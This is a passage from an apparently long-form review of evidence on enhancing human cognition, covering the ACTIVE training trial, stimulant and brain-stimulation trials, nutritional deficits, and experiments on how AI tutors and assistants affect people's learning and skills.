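The most encouraging result from cognitive training concerns dementia and comes from ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), an American trial that enrolled 2,802 adults aged 65 or over in 1998 and 1999. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of training or to an untrained control group. Training consisted of up to ten small-group sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks.

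The memory group learned techniques for remembering words and stories. The reasoning group practised finding the pattern in a series. The speed group trained on computers. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) describes a task in which an object flashed in the centre of the screen and the person had to say which of two possible objects it was. The flashes got shorter as the person improved. The program then added a second target at the edge of the screen, and later moved this target around.

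People who completed at least eight sessions were randomly assigned a second time. About half of them got booster training, with up to four more sessions 11 months after the start of the trial and another four at 35 months.

Immediately after the initial training, 87% of the speed group had reliably improved at the ability they had practised, compared with 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group. Ten years later, the speed and reasoning groups each still had an advantage in the ability they had practised. People in all three groups also reported less difficulty with everyday tasks at that point, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026). These were self-ratings by people who knew they had been trained.

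Coe, Miller and colleagues published the twenty-year results in 2026, in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*. They looked for dementia diagnoses up to the end of 2019 in the records of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people. They could use the records of 2,021 participants. Most of the rest had private plans within Medicare, for which the records are incomplete.

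The main measure was the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of diagnosis in two groups. A ratio of 0.75 means one group's rate was a quarter lower than the control group's.

| Group | People with a dementia diagnosis | Hazard ratio against controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 239 of 491 (49%) | |
| Speed, everyone | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed with boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
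| Speed without boosters | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |
| Reasoning with boosters | 119 of 264 (45%) | 0.83 (0.66 to 1.04) |
| Reasoning without boosters | 76 of 185 (41%) | 0.96 (0.76 to 1.21) |
| Memory with boosters | 123 of 271 (45%) | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.07) |
| Memory without boosters | 79 of 185 (43%) | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.06) |

After adjustment for age, health and other factors, only the speed group with boosters had a significantly lower rate of dementia diagnosis than the controls. There are several reasons to doubt that 18 or fewer hour-long sessions at a computer could prevent a quarter of diagnoses, though they would be among the most cost-effective interventions in medicine if they did.

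The result comes from a subgroup, and the speed group as a whole did not differ significantly from the controls. Each of the three kinds of training came with or without boosters, which makes six comparisons with the control group. If no training worked and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%. This is only a rough guide, because the comparisons share a control group. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, but it did not mention the boosters. They say this was an oversight, and boosters had been part of the trial from the beginning.

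The comparison with the control group is also uneven. Only people who had finished eight sessions could get boosters, and such people tend to be healthier. Among trained people, 52% of those who finished fewer than eight sessions were later diagnosed with dementia, compared with 43% of those who finished eight. The control group had no sessions to attend, so it also includes people who would not have finished eight. This difference cannot fully explain the booster group's better result, because the speed group without boosters had also finished eight sessions and did no better than the controls.

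A fairer test compares people within the speed group who were chosen in the second draw with those who were not. Coe and colleagues report a ratio of 0.81 for this comparison, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00, which is borderline evidence of a benefit.

It is puzzling that ten sessions apparently had no effect over 20 years, while up to eight additional booster sessions lowered the rate of dementia by a quarter. Coe and colleagues suggest that people may need a larger dose, or that the boosters worked because they kept getting harder as people improved. Either is possible, but if each session helps a little, the first ten should have helped somewhat. An earlier analysis did find such a gradual effect at ten years, with 29% less dementia in the speed group as a whole. It used a different definition of dementia but the same participants, so it is not an independent confirmation.

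The contrast with the other kinds of training is also weaker than it appears. With boosters, the ratio was 0.75 for speed training and 0.83 for reasoning training, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Before adjustment, the ratio for reasoning was 0.79, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.98, which would also count as significant. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that speed training is especially effective, although the researchers offer explanations for why it might be. For example, it was the only kind that adapted to each person, and it built automatic habits rather than teaching explicit strategies.

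Insurance claims are an imperfect record of who has dementia. The method that Coe and colleagues used correctly classifies about 85% to 90% of people with dementia and a similar share of those without it. Some people with dementia never get a diagnosis, especially if they rarely see a doctor or have no family to notice the change. Errors that affect all groups equally would hide a real difference more often than they would create a false one. Errors would matter more if the training had changed how often people went to the doctor, and an inactive control group cannot rule that out. One of the researchers owns stock in the company that sells the speed training.

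The effect would be very valuable if real, but it would not show that anyone became more capable than they had been in their prime, which is the kind of gain that matters for self-improvement. The participants were 74 on average when they started, and nearly half of the controls were later diagnosed. A lower rate of diagnosis means that fewer people had lost their normal abilities by a given age.

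### Why practice gains stay narrow

S.F.'s case suggests an explanation. Much of what people gain from practice is a better strategy for the task, one that depends on particular features of the material. S.F. could remember digits as running times because times consist of digits. That strategy doesn't help with remembering letters, let alone with solving a puzzle or following an argument.

Research on mental arithmetic fits this account. People get faster with practice, rapidly at first and then more slowly, along a curve called the power law of practice. *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement* (Delaney, Reder and Staszewski) found that the law holds for each strategy separately. A person who switches from working out an answer in several steps to recalling it from memory moves onto a new curve. Practice with one strategy mostly improves that strategy, so it is not surprising that it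 does little for other tasks.

Strategies may also explain the small gains on memory tasks that people have not practised. Dunning and Holmes (2014), in *Does working memory training promote the use of strategies*, asked people how they approached such tasks before and after ten sessions of training. Those whose training got harder as they improved did better on some of the tasks and made more use of strategies such as grouping items. Grouping helps on many memory tests, so it would produce near transfer even if working memory capacity did not increase.

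The original hope for working-memory training relied on a correlation between skill at n-back and skill at reasoning. Correlations are a poor guide to what training will do. Genes, health and education may affect both skills, and practice at n-back changes none of these causes. Similarly, tall people tend to have long arms, but stretching someone's arms would not make them taller. This explanation isn't specific to brains, so an AI system that trained itself on a single kind of task might fail to improve at other kinds for similar reasons.

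### The case for wider transfer

Some researchers think that training may still produce far transfer. Most of the discouraging evidence comes from short programmes built around one or two tasks, and an average effect of zero could hide a few programmes that work. Two trials published in 2026 give this view some support.

In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, older adults trained either working memory alone or a wider set of abilities that included switching between tasks and resisting impulses. They were tested on a simulated week in which they had to remember to do things at the right moment, such as taking medicine after breakfast or checking their blood pressure after two minutes. The group with the wider training improved more than an active control group on every type of task in the simulation, while the group that trained only working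 memory had an advantage only on the regular, predictable ones.

The other, *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*, involved 89 children aged about nine. After six training sessions, they had improved at exact calculation but not at estimation. Exact calculation requires keeping intermediate results in mind, while estimation relies much less on working memory. The researchers conclude that transfer depends on how much the new task has in common with the abilities trained.

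Both trials need repeating, especially the one with children, which had only about 30 in each group. But their results are plausible because the benefits appeared in tasks that overlapped with the training. Overlap could also explain an earlier finding, cited by Coe and colleagues, that older people who had speed training had caused fewer collisions six years later. Drivers have to watch the road ahead while noticing things at the edge of their vision, which is close to what the training required.

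If transfer depends on overlap, a programme could produce broad gains by training many different abilities, but it would need far more than the ten hours or so that most trials allow. Schooling already works somewhat like this, and it is still the most effective known way to raise an individual's scores.

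## Controlled trials of drugs and brain stimulation

Practice mostly improves the skill being practised. Drugs and electrical stimulation act on the brain directly, so they might improve many kinds of thinking at once with far less effort. They also suit controlled trials, because researchers can give some volunteers a dummy pill, or switch the current off after a few seconds, without revealing who received the real treatment.

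### Three stimulants

Healthy people who take prescription drugs to think better mostly choose methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine or modafinil. Doctors prescribe the first two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, which causes overwhelming daytime sleepiness.

Brain cells signal to each other by releasing chemicals, which they then take back up through molecular pumps. Methylphenidate blocks the pump for dopamine and, more weakly, the one for noradrenaline, so both chemicals stay active for longer. Dextroamphetamine does this too, and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil blocks the dopamine pump only weakly and affects several other signalling chemicals. Dopamine is important for motivation and noradrenaline for alertness, but nobody knows exactly how any of the three drugs would improve thinking, according to Roberts,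 Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*

Trials in patients or sleep-deprived people are a poor guide to how these drugs affect healthy, rested people. Performance seems to follow an inverted U, with both too little and too much dopamine and noradrenaline impairing thinking. If people with ADHD start on the low side, as Roberts and colleagues suggest, a dose that brings them up to the peak could push a healthy person past it.

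### Pooled effects in healthy, rested adults

Roberts and colleagues combined 47 studies that compared a single dose with a placebo in healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. The table gives effect sizes, and an asterisk marks those statistically distinguishable from zero.

| What the tests measured | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
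| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Holding back an automatic response | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Updating the contents of working memory | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | (one study) |

Each of these tests measures something much narrower than general ability. Even methylphenidate, the drug with the best results, had no detectable effect on four of the seven functions.

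The two very large estimates for dextroamphetamine come from two or three studies each, and the results vary so much that the interval for sustained attention runs from −0.40 to 2.55. Roberts and colleagues go too far in concluding that dextroamphetamine does not improve cognition and that researchers can probably stop considering it. Its overall estimate is the same as methylphenidate's and is not statistically significant only because the interval is wider, from −0.06 to 0.47.

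Some of the significant results in the table are also fragile. Methylphenidate's effect on holding back a response stops being significant if any one of four studies is left out. Modafinil's effect on updating is the only significant result among the eight functions tested, and the differences between the eight could easily be due to chance. The true effects may also be smaller than those in the table, because 22 published papers did not report the numbers needed for the analysis, and many of those papers had found no effect.

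Other reviews give similar figures. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* covers 19 trials in rested adults and found an overall effect size of 0.10. An earlier review of amphetamine and methylphenidate, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, included 1,409 people. It found a medium-sized benefit for memory after a delay, but also signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (2021), a trial of methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine in healthy men, found only a few small effects.

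Recalling a list of words is fairly different from the thinking that people take these drugs to improve. *Neurocognitive enhancement or impairment* pooled the few studies that tested abilities closer to that kind of thinking. Stimulants improved accuracy on tests of processing speed by 0.28 but had no detectable effect on planning or decision-making.

### Sitting an exam on methylphenidate

Students often take methylphenidate to revise. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports a trial in which 75 healthy undergraduates spent 35 minutes studying four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebos.

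The placebo group averaged 37.8 out of 72 points, the group that took the drug before studying averaged 39.4, and the group that took it before the exam averaged 40.9. None of these differences was statistically significant. But the trial does not rule out a benefit, because the 3-point lead of the group that took the drug before the exam over the placebo group is about a third of a standard deviation, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way.

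### The knapsack experiment

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) reports a more sensitive trial with a harder task. Forty healthy people aged 18 to 35 each came in four times, at least a week apart. On each visit they took an identical-looking capsule containing 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. The drug doses were high by clinical standards. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which, and the order varied between people.

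Ninety minutes later the volunteers began a set of packing problems. Suppose a knapsack can hold 10 kg. A tent weighs 6 kg and is worth 13 points, while a stove and a lamp weigh 5 kg each and are worth 10 points each. The tent has the highest value per kilogram, so the obvious method is to pack it first. Neither of the other items fits in the remaining 4 kg, so the score is 13. Packing the stove and the lamp instead scores 20.

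With three items the answer is easy to see. The real problems had 10 or 12 items, and 12 items can be combined in 4,096 ways, so people needed a systematic approach. They moved items in and out on a screen that tracked the total weight and value. They tried each of eight problems twice, with four minutes for each attempt.

The drugs made people work harder. Methylphenidate added about 29 seconds and 6 moves per attempt, and dextroamphetamine about 19 seconds and 7 moves. Modafinil added 9 seconds and 2 moves, which could be due to chance. People on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones when taking a placebo. The University of Cambridge, where one of the researchers works, puts the average increase in time on methylphenidate at around 50%.

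The extra work did not improve people's results. They found the best answer about half the time, so they had plenty of room to improve. The drugs had no significant effect on this rate, which fell slightly by the best estimate, from 50% to about 46% on a problem of average difficulty. The total value that people packed did fall by a statistically significant amount, but the estimated loss was tiny, at 0.003, apparently on a scale where the best possible value is 1. The trial's registration, *Pharmaceutical enhancement of complex problem-solving in healthy adults* (2017), lists finding the best answer as the main outcome and closeness to the best value as a secondary one. The safest conclusion is that the drugs did not help, rather than that they did much harm.

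Bowman and colleagues put more weight on quality of effort, their term for the average gain in value per move. It fell sharply with all three drugs. Some of that fall is automatic, because anyone who makes more moves and ends up with the same value has gained less per move. The first full knapsack each person packed, before the extra moves had accumulated, is better evidence that the drugs made people less systematic, because it had fewer items in common with the best answer when people were on the drugs.

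### Who gains and who loses

The volunteers who did best on placebo declined the most on the drugs. People whose moves were more productive than average on placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, and those who had been below average tended to rise above it. According to the University of Cambridge, people in the top quarter on placebo often fell to the bottom quarter on methylphenidate.

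A weaker performer on the drugs could rise above the group's new average without doing any better than before, because productivity fell across the group and people became more alike. According to the university, weaker performers improved only very occasionally, and then slightly.

Luck could explain part of the reversal. People selected for an unusually good session will probably do worse in the next one, whether they take a drug or a placebo. Bowman and colleagues reject this explanation because the order of the drugs was random, but a random order does not prevent this effect. A stronger argument against it is that luck alone would bring the best performers back towards the average, not below it. Still, the pattern needs to be replicated. People who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, which is odd for two drugs that act so similarly.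 Standard tests of memory and reaction time also did not predict whom the drugs would affect most.

A larger experiment found a similar split. In *Methylphenidate enhances or impairs the cognitive control of Pavlovian bias*, Geurts, den Ouden and colleagues (2026) taught 100 healthy people which pictures of mushrooms to collect and which to leave. The volunteers also learned, separately, that certain patterns meant winning or losing money. When these patterns later appeared behind the mushrooms, they were irrelevant to the choice, but people became more inclined to collect a mushroom in front of a winning pattern. Methylphenidate did not change this bias on average, but it weakened the bias in people with low working-memory capacity and strengthened it in people with high capacity. This result fits the inverted U, but it is not an independent confirmation because the same volunteers had shown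 a similar pattern in an earlier study.

*Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) examined who benefits from stimulants among nearly 12,000 American children aged 8 to 11. Children with ADHD had better school grades and test results if they took a stimulant, and children who slept too little had better grades if they took one. Well-rested children without ADHD reacted about a tenth of a second faster on a stimulant but did no better otherwise. The study did not assign the drugs at random, so other differences between the children could have contributed to these results.

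Brain scans suggest that stimulants mostly make people more wakeful and more willing to persist, which would leave a rested, motivated person with little to gain from them. In 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning, networks involved in wakefulness and reward differed from those of other children, and much of the pattern resembled that of children who slept longer. Kay and colleagues found the same main changes in five healthy adults after a dose of methylphenidate. They found no change in the networks usually associated with attention, although *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* reported a change in the attention network with a related drug, using a different definition of that network.

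### Brain stimulation

Electrical stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. The current can be steady, alternate at a chosen rhythm, or vary at random. The usual aim is to make the brain cells underneath slightly more likely to fire. Magnetic stimulation uses pulses from a coil held near the head. Unlike a pill, either method can target a brain region thought to be important for the task.

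*Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (2025) reports one of the more careful recent trials, in which 72 people learned mathematics for five days. Some received random-noise stimulation over the front of the brain, some received it over the parietal region, towards the back, and the rest had sham stimulation. People whose frontal and parietal regions already worked closely together learned calculation better. Stimulation helped those with weaker connections, who would normally have learned less, but only when applied over the front of the brain.

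As with the drugs, the people who gained were those who started at a disadvantage. But groups of 24 are hardly bigger than those in the small working-memory trials, and looking for a benefit in only some members of a group makes the estimate even less certain.

Work on other kinds of stimulation is at a similar stage. *Gamma tACS over the prefrontal and parietal cortices enhances episodic memory performance*, a 2026 trial, reports that a fast alternating current improved memory for events. It also describes studies in which magnetic stimulation affected healthy adults' memory, and notes that responses vary widely from person to person. *Optimizing tACS for working memory* (Mitterová, Pupíková and colleagues, 2025) found that the effects of alternating current differed between healthy older people and people with mild cognitive impairment. Another method stimulates the vagus nerve through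 the skin of the ear. *Sorting the mind* cites a meta-analysis that put this method's overall effect on cognition in healthy people at 0.21, the same as the figure for methylphenidate.

Stimulation can also improve one ability at the expense of another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which people learned a new set of number symbols. Stimulating one brain region helped people learn the symbols but made them use the symbols less automatically, while stimulating another region did the reverse. If the experiment had measured only learning speed, stimulating the first region would have seemed purely beneficial.

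### Repairing a deficit

None of these methods improves cognition nearly as much as medicine can when a brain lacks something it needs. The clearest case is phenylketonuria, a rare inherited condition in which the body cannot break down phenylalanine, a component of most protein. Phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the growing brain. Most untreated children have a severe intellectual disability, often with an IQ below 50. Most children who start a diet very low in phenylalanine within the first weeks of life grow up with an IQ in the normal range. The difference is often 40 points or more, an effect size well over 2.

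Iodine has a smaller effect on each person but matters to far more people. The body needs it to make thyroid hormone, which guides the growth of the brain before and after birth. Children in severely deficient areas score roughly 12 IQ points below similar children who get enough, though these areas also tend to be poor, which may account for some of the gap. Adding iodine to salt prevents the deficiency for a few cents per person each year. (Better nutrition may also have contributed to the rise in average test scores during the twentieth century.)

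Children with about 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood score around 7 IQ points lower on average than children with about 2 micrograms, after adjustment for differences between their families. Countries that took lead out of petrol and paint therefore probably raised the IQ scores of a whole generation.

"Repair" is a slightly misleading word for these successes, because most of them prevent damage rather than reverse it. In an American trial, 780 toddlers with raised lead levels received either a placebo or a drug that removes lead from the blood. The drug lowered lead levels, but three years later the treated children scored no better on tests than those given the placebo. Iodine does little for an adult whose brain developed without enough of it, although supplements have modestly improved some test scores in deficient schoolchildren. A stimulant that restores a tired person's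 concentration is closer to repair, but the effect lasts only until the drug wears off.

### Small gains and the question of a ceiling

A working brain depends on many things at once, and the lack of any one of them can be disastrous. Supplying what is missing brings a large gain, but then something else becomes the limit. Phenylketonuria therefore doesn't show that chemistry could add 40 points to a healthy person's IQ. Similarly, someone with plenty of iodine gains nothing from more, and a large excess can harm the thyroid.

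The small gains from stimulants also don't prove that healthy brains are already at their limit. All three drugs act largely on the same signalling systems, and doctors adopted them to treat sleepiness and inattention. The trials mostly show that rested, healthy adults are not short of dopamine and noradrenaline. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of changes that nobody has tried.

Some people score above 145 on IQ tests with brains built from the same materials as everyone else's, so the average score of 100 is not a physical limit. But the inherited part of that difference seems to come from thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect, and many of them act while the brain is growing. A drug taken in adulthood could not easily reproduce their combined effect. Evolution may also have already made most of the simple improvements that have no serious drawbacks.

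The trials therefore support the fairly specific claim that changing one or two aspects of a healthy adult brain's chemistry brings little improvement and may make some people worse. We don't yet know whether a more complicated set of changes would work if we understood the brain better.

The trials also don't rule out small benefits. A crossover trial such as the knapsack experiment is more precise than one that compares separate groups, because each person acts as their own control. If people's scores on two visits correlate at 0.7, then with 40 people the margin of error for one drug against placebo is about 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points, so the trial would usually miss a real gain of 2 points. Such a gain would barely matter to a student sitting one exam, but it might matter across a profession if it lasted for decades and had no side effects.

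Single-dose trials cannot test whether a drug's benefit would last with repeated use. People might benefit more as they learned when to take the drug, or less as their bodies adapted to it. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine also carry a risk of dependence. Roberts and colleagues found enough data to pool only for short-term use. The effects of separate doses do not accumulate either, because each wears off within a few hours and leaves only what the person learned or made in the meantime.

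## Experiments on thinking with external tools

A stimulant wears off within hours, but a tool works for as long as someone has it. To find out whether the tool also makes its user more able, a researcher has to measure the same person's performance with it and then without it.

Many studies of AI assistants measure only how people perform while using one. Experiments that also tested people afterwards found that a tool can greatly improve someone's work and still leave them no better, or slightly worse, at working alone.

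### An AI tutor in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on exercises, then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the exercises. Both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades, so they had a reason to try hard at both.

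The classes differed only in what they could use during practice. Some had their textbooks and notes, and others also had one of two chatbots that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The plain tutor worked much like ChatGPT and gave answers when pupils asked for them. The safeguarded tutor had the correct solution to each exercise, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The school assigns pupils to ordinary classes at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start.

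An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives more detailed results. The average scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100 and are adjusted for earlier grades and other differences.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| Plain tutor | 42 | 27 |
| Safeguarded tutor | 65 | 32 |

The plain tutor raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was about 5 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 10 points. So the trial is good evidence of some harm, but the size of that harm is uncertain. The safeguarded tutor more than doubled practice scores, yet its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had used only books.

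Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mostly used the plain tutor as a crutch, getting answers from it that they would otherwise have had to work out. The tutor may also have misled them, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?" If its errors explained the pupils' losses on the exam, those losses should have been largest on problems whose practice versions the tutor tended to get wrong. There was no clear sign of this for errors of reasoning, by far the most common kind.

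The pupils did not notice the problem. Those with the plain tutor did not think they had learned less, and those with the safeguarded tutor thought it had helped them do better in the exam. Any mind that tries to direct its own improvement could therefore choose badly if it picks tools by how helpful they feel.

The exam came straight after the practice and covered the same material, so the trial measured how much pupils learned from a practice session. It does not show that anyone lost a skill they already had.

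### What people keep when the tool is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes with a much newer model. In the first experiment, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, and another group worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of them, and the other group solved 74%.

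Much of that gap seems to have come from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without the assistant and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weakest solvers remained in the AI group. A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, screened everyone on unaided problems at the start. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, an effect size of 0.20 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.36).

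In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems without it. People who had asked it for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as those who never had it. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people chose how to use the assistant, and the less motivated may have chosen to copy. Their pay also did not depend on correct answers, so some of the loss may reflect unwillingness to try.

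In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library afterwards, an effect size of 0.74. The few who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%, while those who handed over the work averaged 39%. But each of these averages comes from only a handful of people, because only 26 had the assistant and the researchers sorted them into six styles of use.

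The largest of these trials found no loss. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. They had to study several sources, work out what had gone wrong and write a reply. Access to GPT-4.1 raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.83 among those with more, which closed three quarters of the gap. Everyone then answered questions without AI. Those who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

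These later questions were about the same business problem, including its underlying cause, so they tested whether people had understood the case they had just worked on. Someone could do well on them without being any better at the next case. Participants could also earn up to $18 for good work, which gave them a reason to read what the assistant wrote. People who used the assistant heavily did well on the main task whether or not they put in much effort themselves, but those who put in more effort did much better on the later questions.

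These results fit research on practice, which suggests that people mostly get better at what they do, so a person who copies answers gets better at copying. Performance with a tool is therefore a poor guide to what its user has learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles while using AI overestimated how well they did later without it.

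Short trials cannot establish what years of use does. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years of records from a commercial mathematics platform since the release of ChatGPT, and reports that pupils spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The study did not assign AI use at random, so it relies on comparing problems that were easier to hand to a chatbot with problems that were harder to hand over, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

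### Tools designed to teach

AI tools need not harm learning, but people seem to be poor at rationing their own use of them. Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning* describes an experiment in which more than 200 members of chess clubs trained with an AI tutor for three months. All of them got automatic tips at certain points in their games. Half could also ask for help at any time, including having the tutor reveal the best move. This half improved by 30%, while those who got only the automatic tips improved by 64%, and a difference remained weeks later. Students used the extra help sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. In interviews they said they knew this was bad for their chess.

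Both groups in that experiment had an AI tutor, so the results don't show whether having one is better than having none. The same is true of a trial by Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They analysed results from 770 high-school students in Taipei who took a five-month programming course with the same chatbot. Half got exercises in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm used their conversations and attempted solutions to estimate what they had mastered, then picked the difficulty of the next exercise. Choosing exercises this way, rather than in a fixed order, raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations in a written exam without AI.

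*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters using example positions. Afterwards, each grandmaster solved more puzzles of the same kind than before, though only one to five more out of 12 or 16. There was no comparison group, and a correct answer meant the move that AlphaZero preferred. Still, grandmasters have no obvious deficit to repair, so this is a small piece of evidence that a tool can teach experts something new.

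### Doctors who use AI every day

The pupils in Turkey missed a chance to learn. Losing a skill already mastered would be more worrying, and the best-known evidence of such loss comes from colonoscopy. A doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

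The doctors may have come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it. However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who did not get AI during the same months, whereas the study of Norway's school reform could use municipalities that had not yet made the change. Anything else that changed at the clinics, such as workload or the kind of patient other doctors referred, could therefore look like an effect of AI. Patients in the later period were about three years younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

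A later study was more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and was 36.3% after the software was removed. The difference between the periods before and after AI almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because some of the doctors with low rates did few examinations in the last period. Among experienced doctors, the rate hardly changed. It was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

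The two studies may both be right. The doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped, so any loss of attention might have been temporary. Experienced doctors in Norway also got no benefit from the software, so they were unlikely to become dependent on it. But the Norwegian study had no separate comparison group either, and its margin of error does not rule out a moderate loss. It is plausible but unproven that routine use of AI erodes established skills.

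### People and AI as a team

If a tool is always available, its user may not care how well they perform without it. A more relevant question is then whether a person with an AI system does better than the system alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when the human was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. Nearly all of these experiments used AI systems far weaker than today's, so the averages are now mostly of historical interest.

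*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medicine, found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. If these scores were percentages of cases diagnosed correctly, a doctor who settled every disagreement with the model by tossing a coin would average 83%. The doctors apparently ignored much of what the model could have told them, or did not ask for it as skilfully as the researchers did, and this may still be true of doctors who use AI.

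Teams of people and AI can do well when the work is divided sensibly. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and had 44% less reading to do. Another approach is to combine separate opinions. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone. People and models made different mistakes, so one often corrected the other.

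The 2026 trials with newer models do not settle whether a person working with AI does better than the AI alone. Cruces and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who did not, and did not report how well GPT-4.1 would have done alone. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 had every answer in its instructions, so a person could not improve its answers and could only introduce mistakes. As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and the older results suggest that people will then often make the outcome worse unless they learn when to defer to the model.

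### Whether a notebook can be part of a mind

Taking a tool away to see what someone can "really" do assumes that the tool is separate from the person. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged this assumption in *The Extended Mind* (1998), twelve years before Chalmers named the proportionality thesis.

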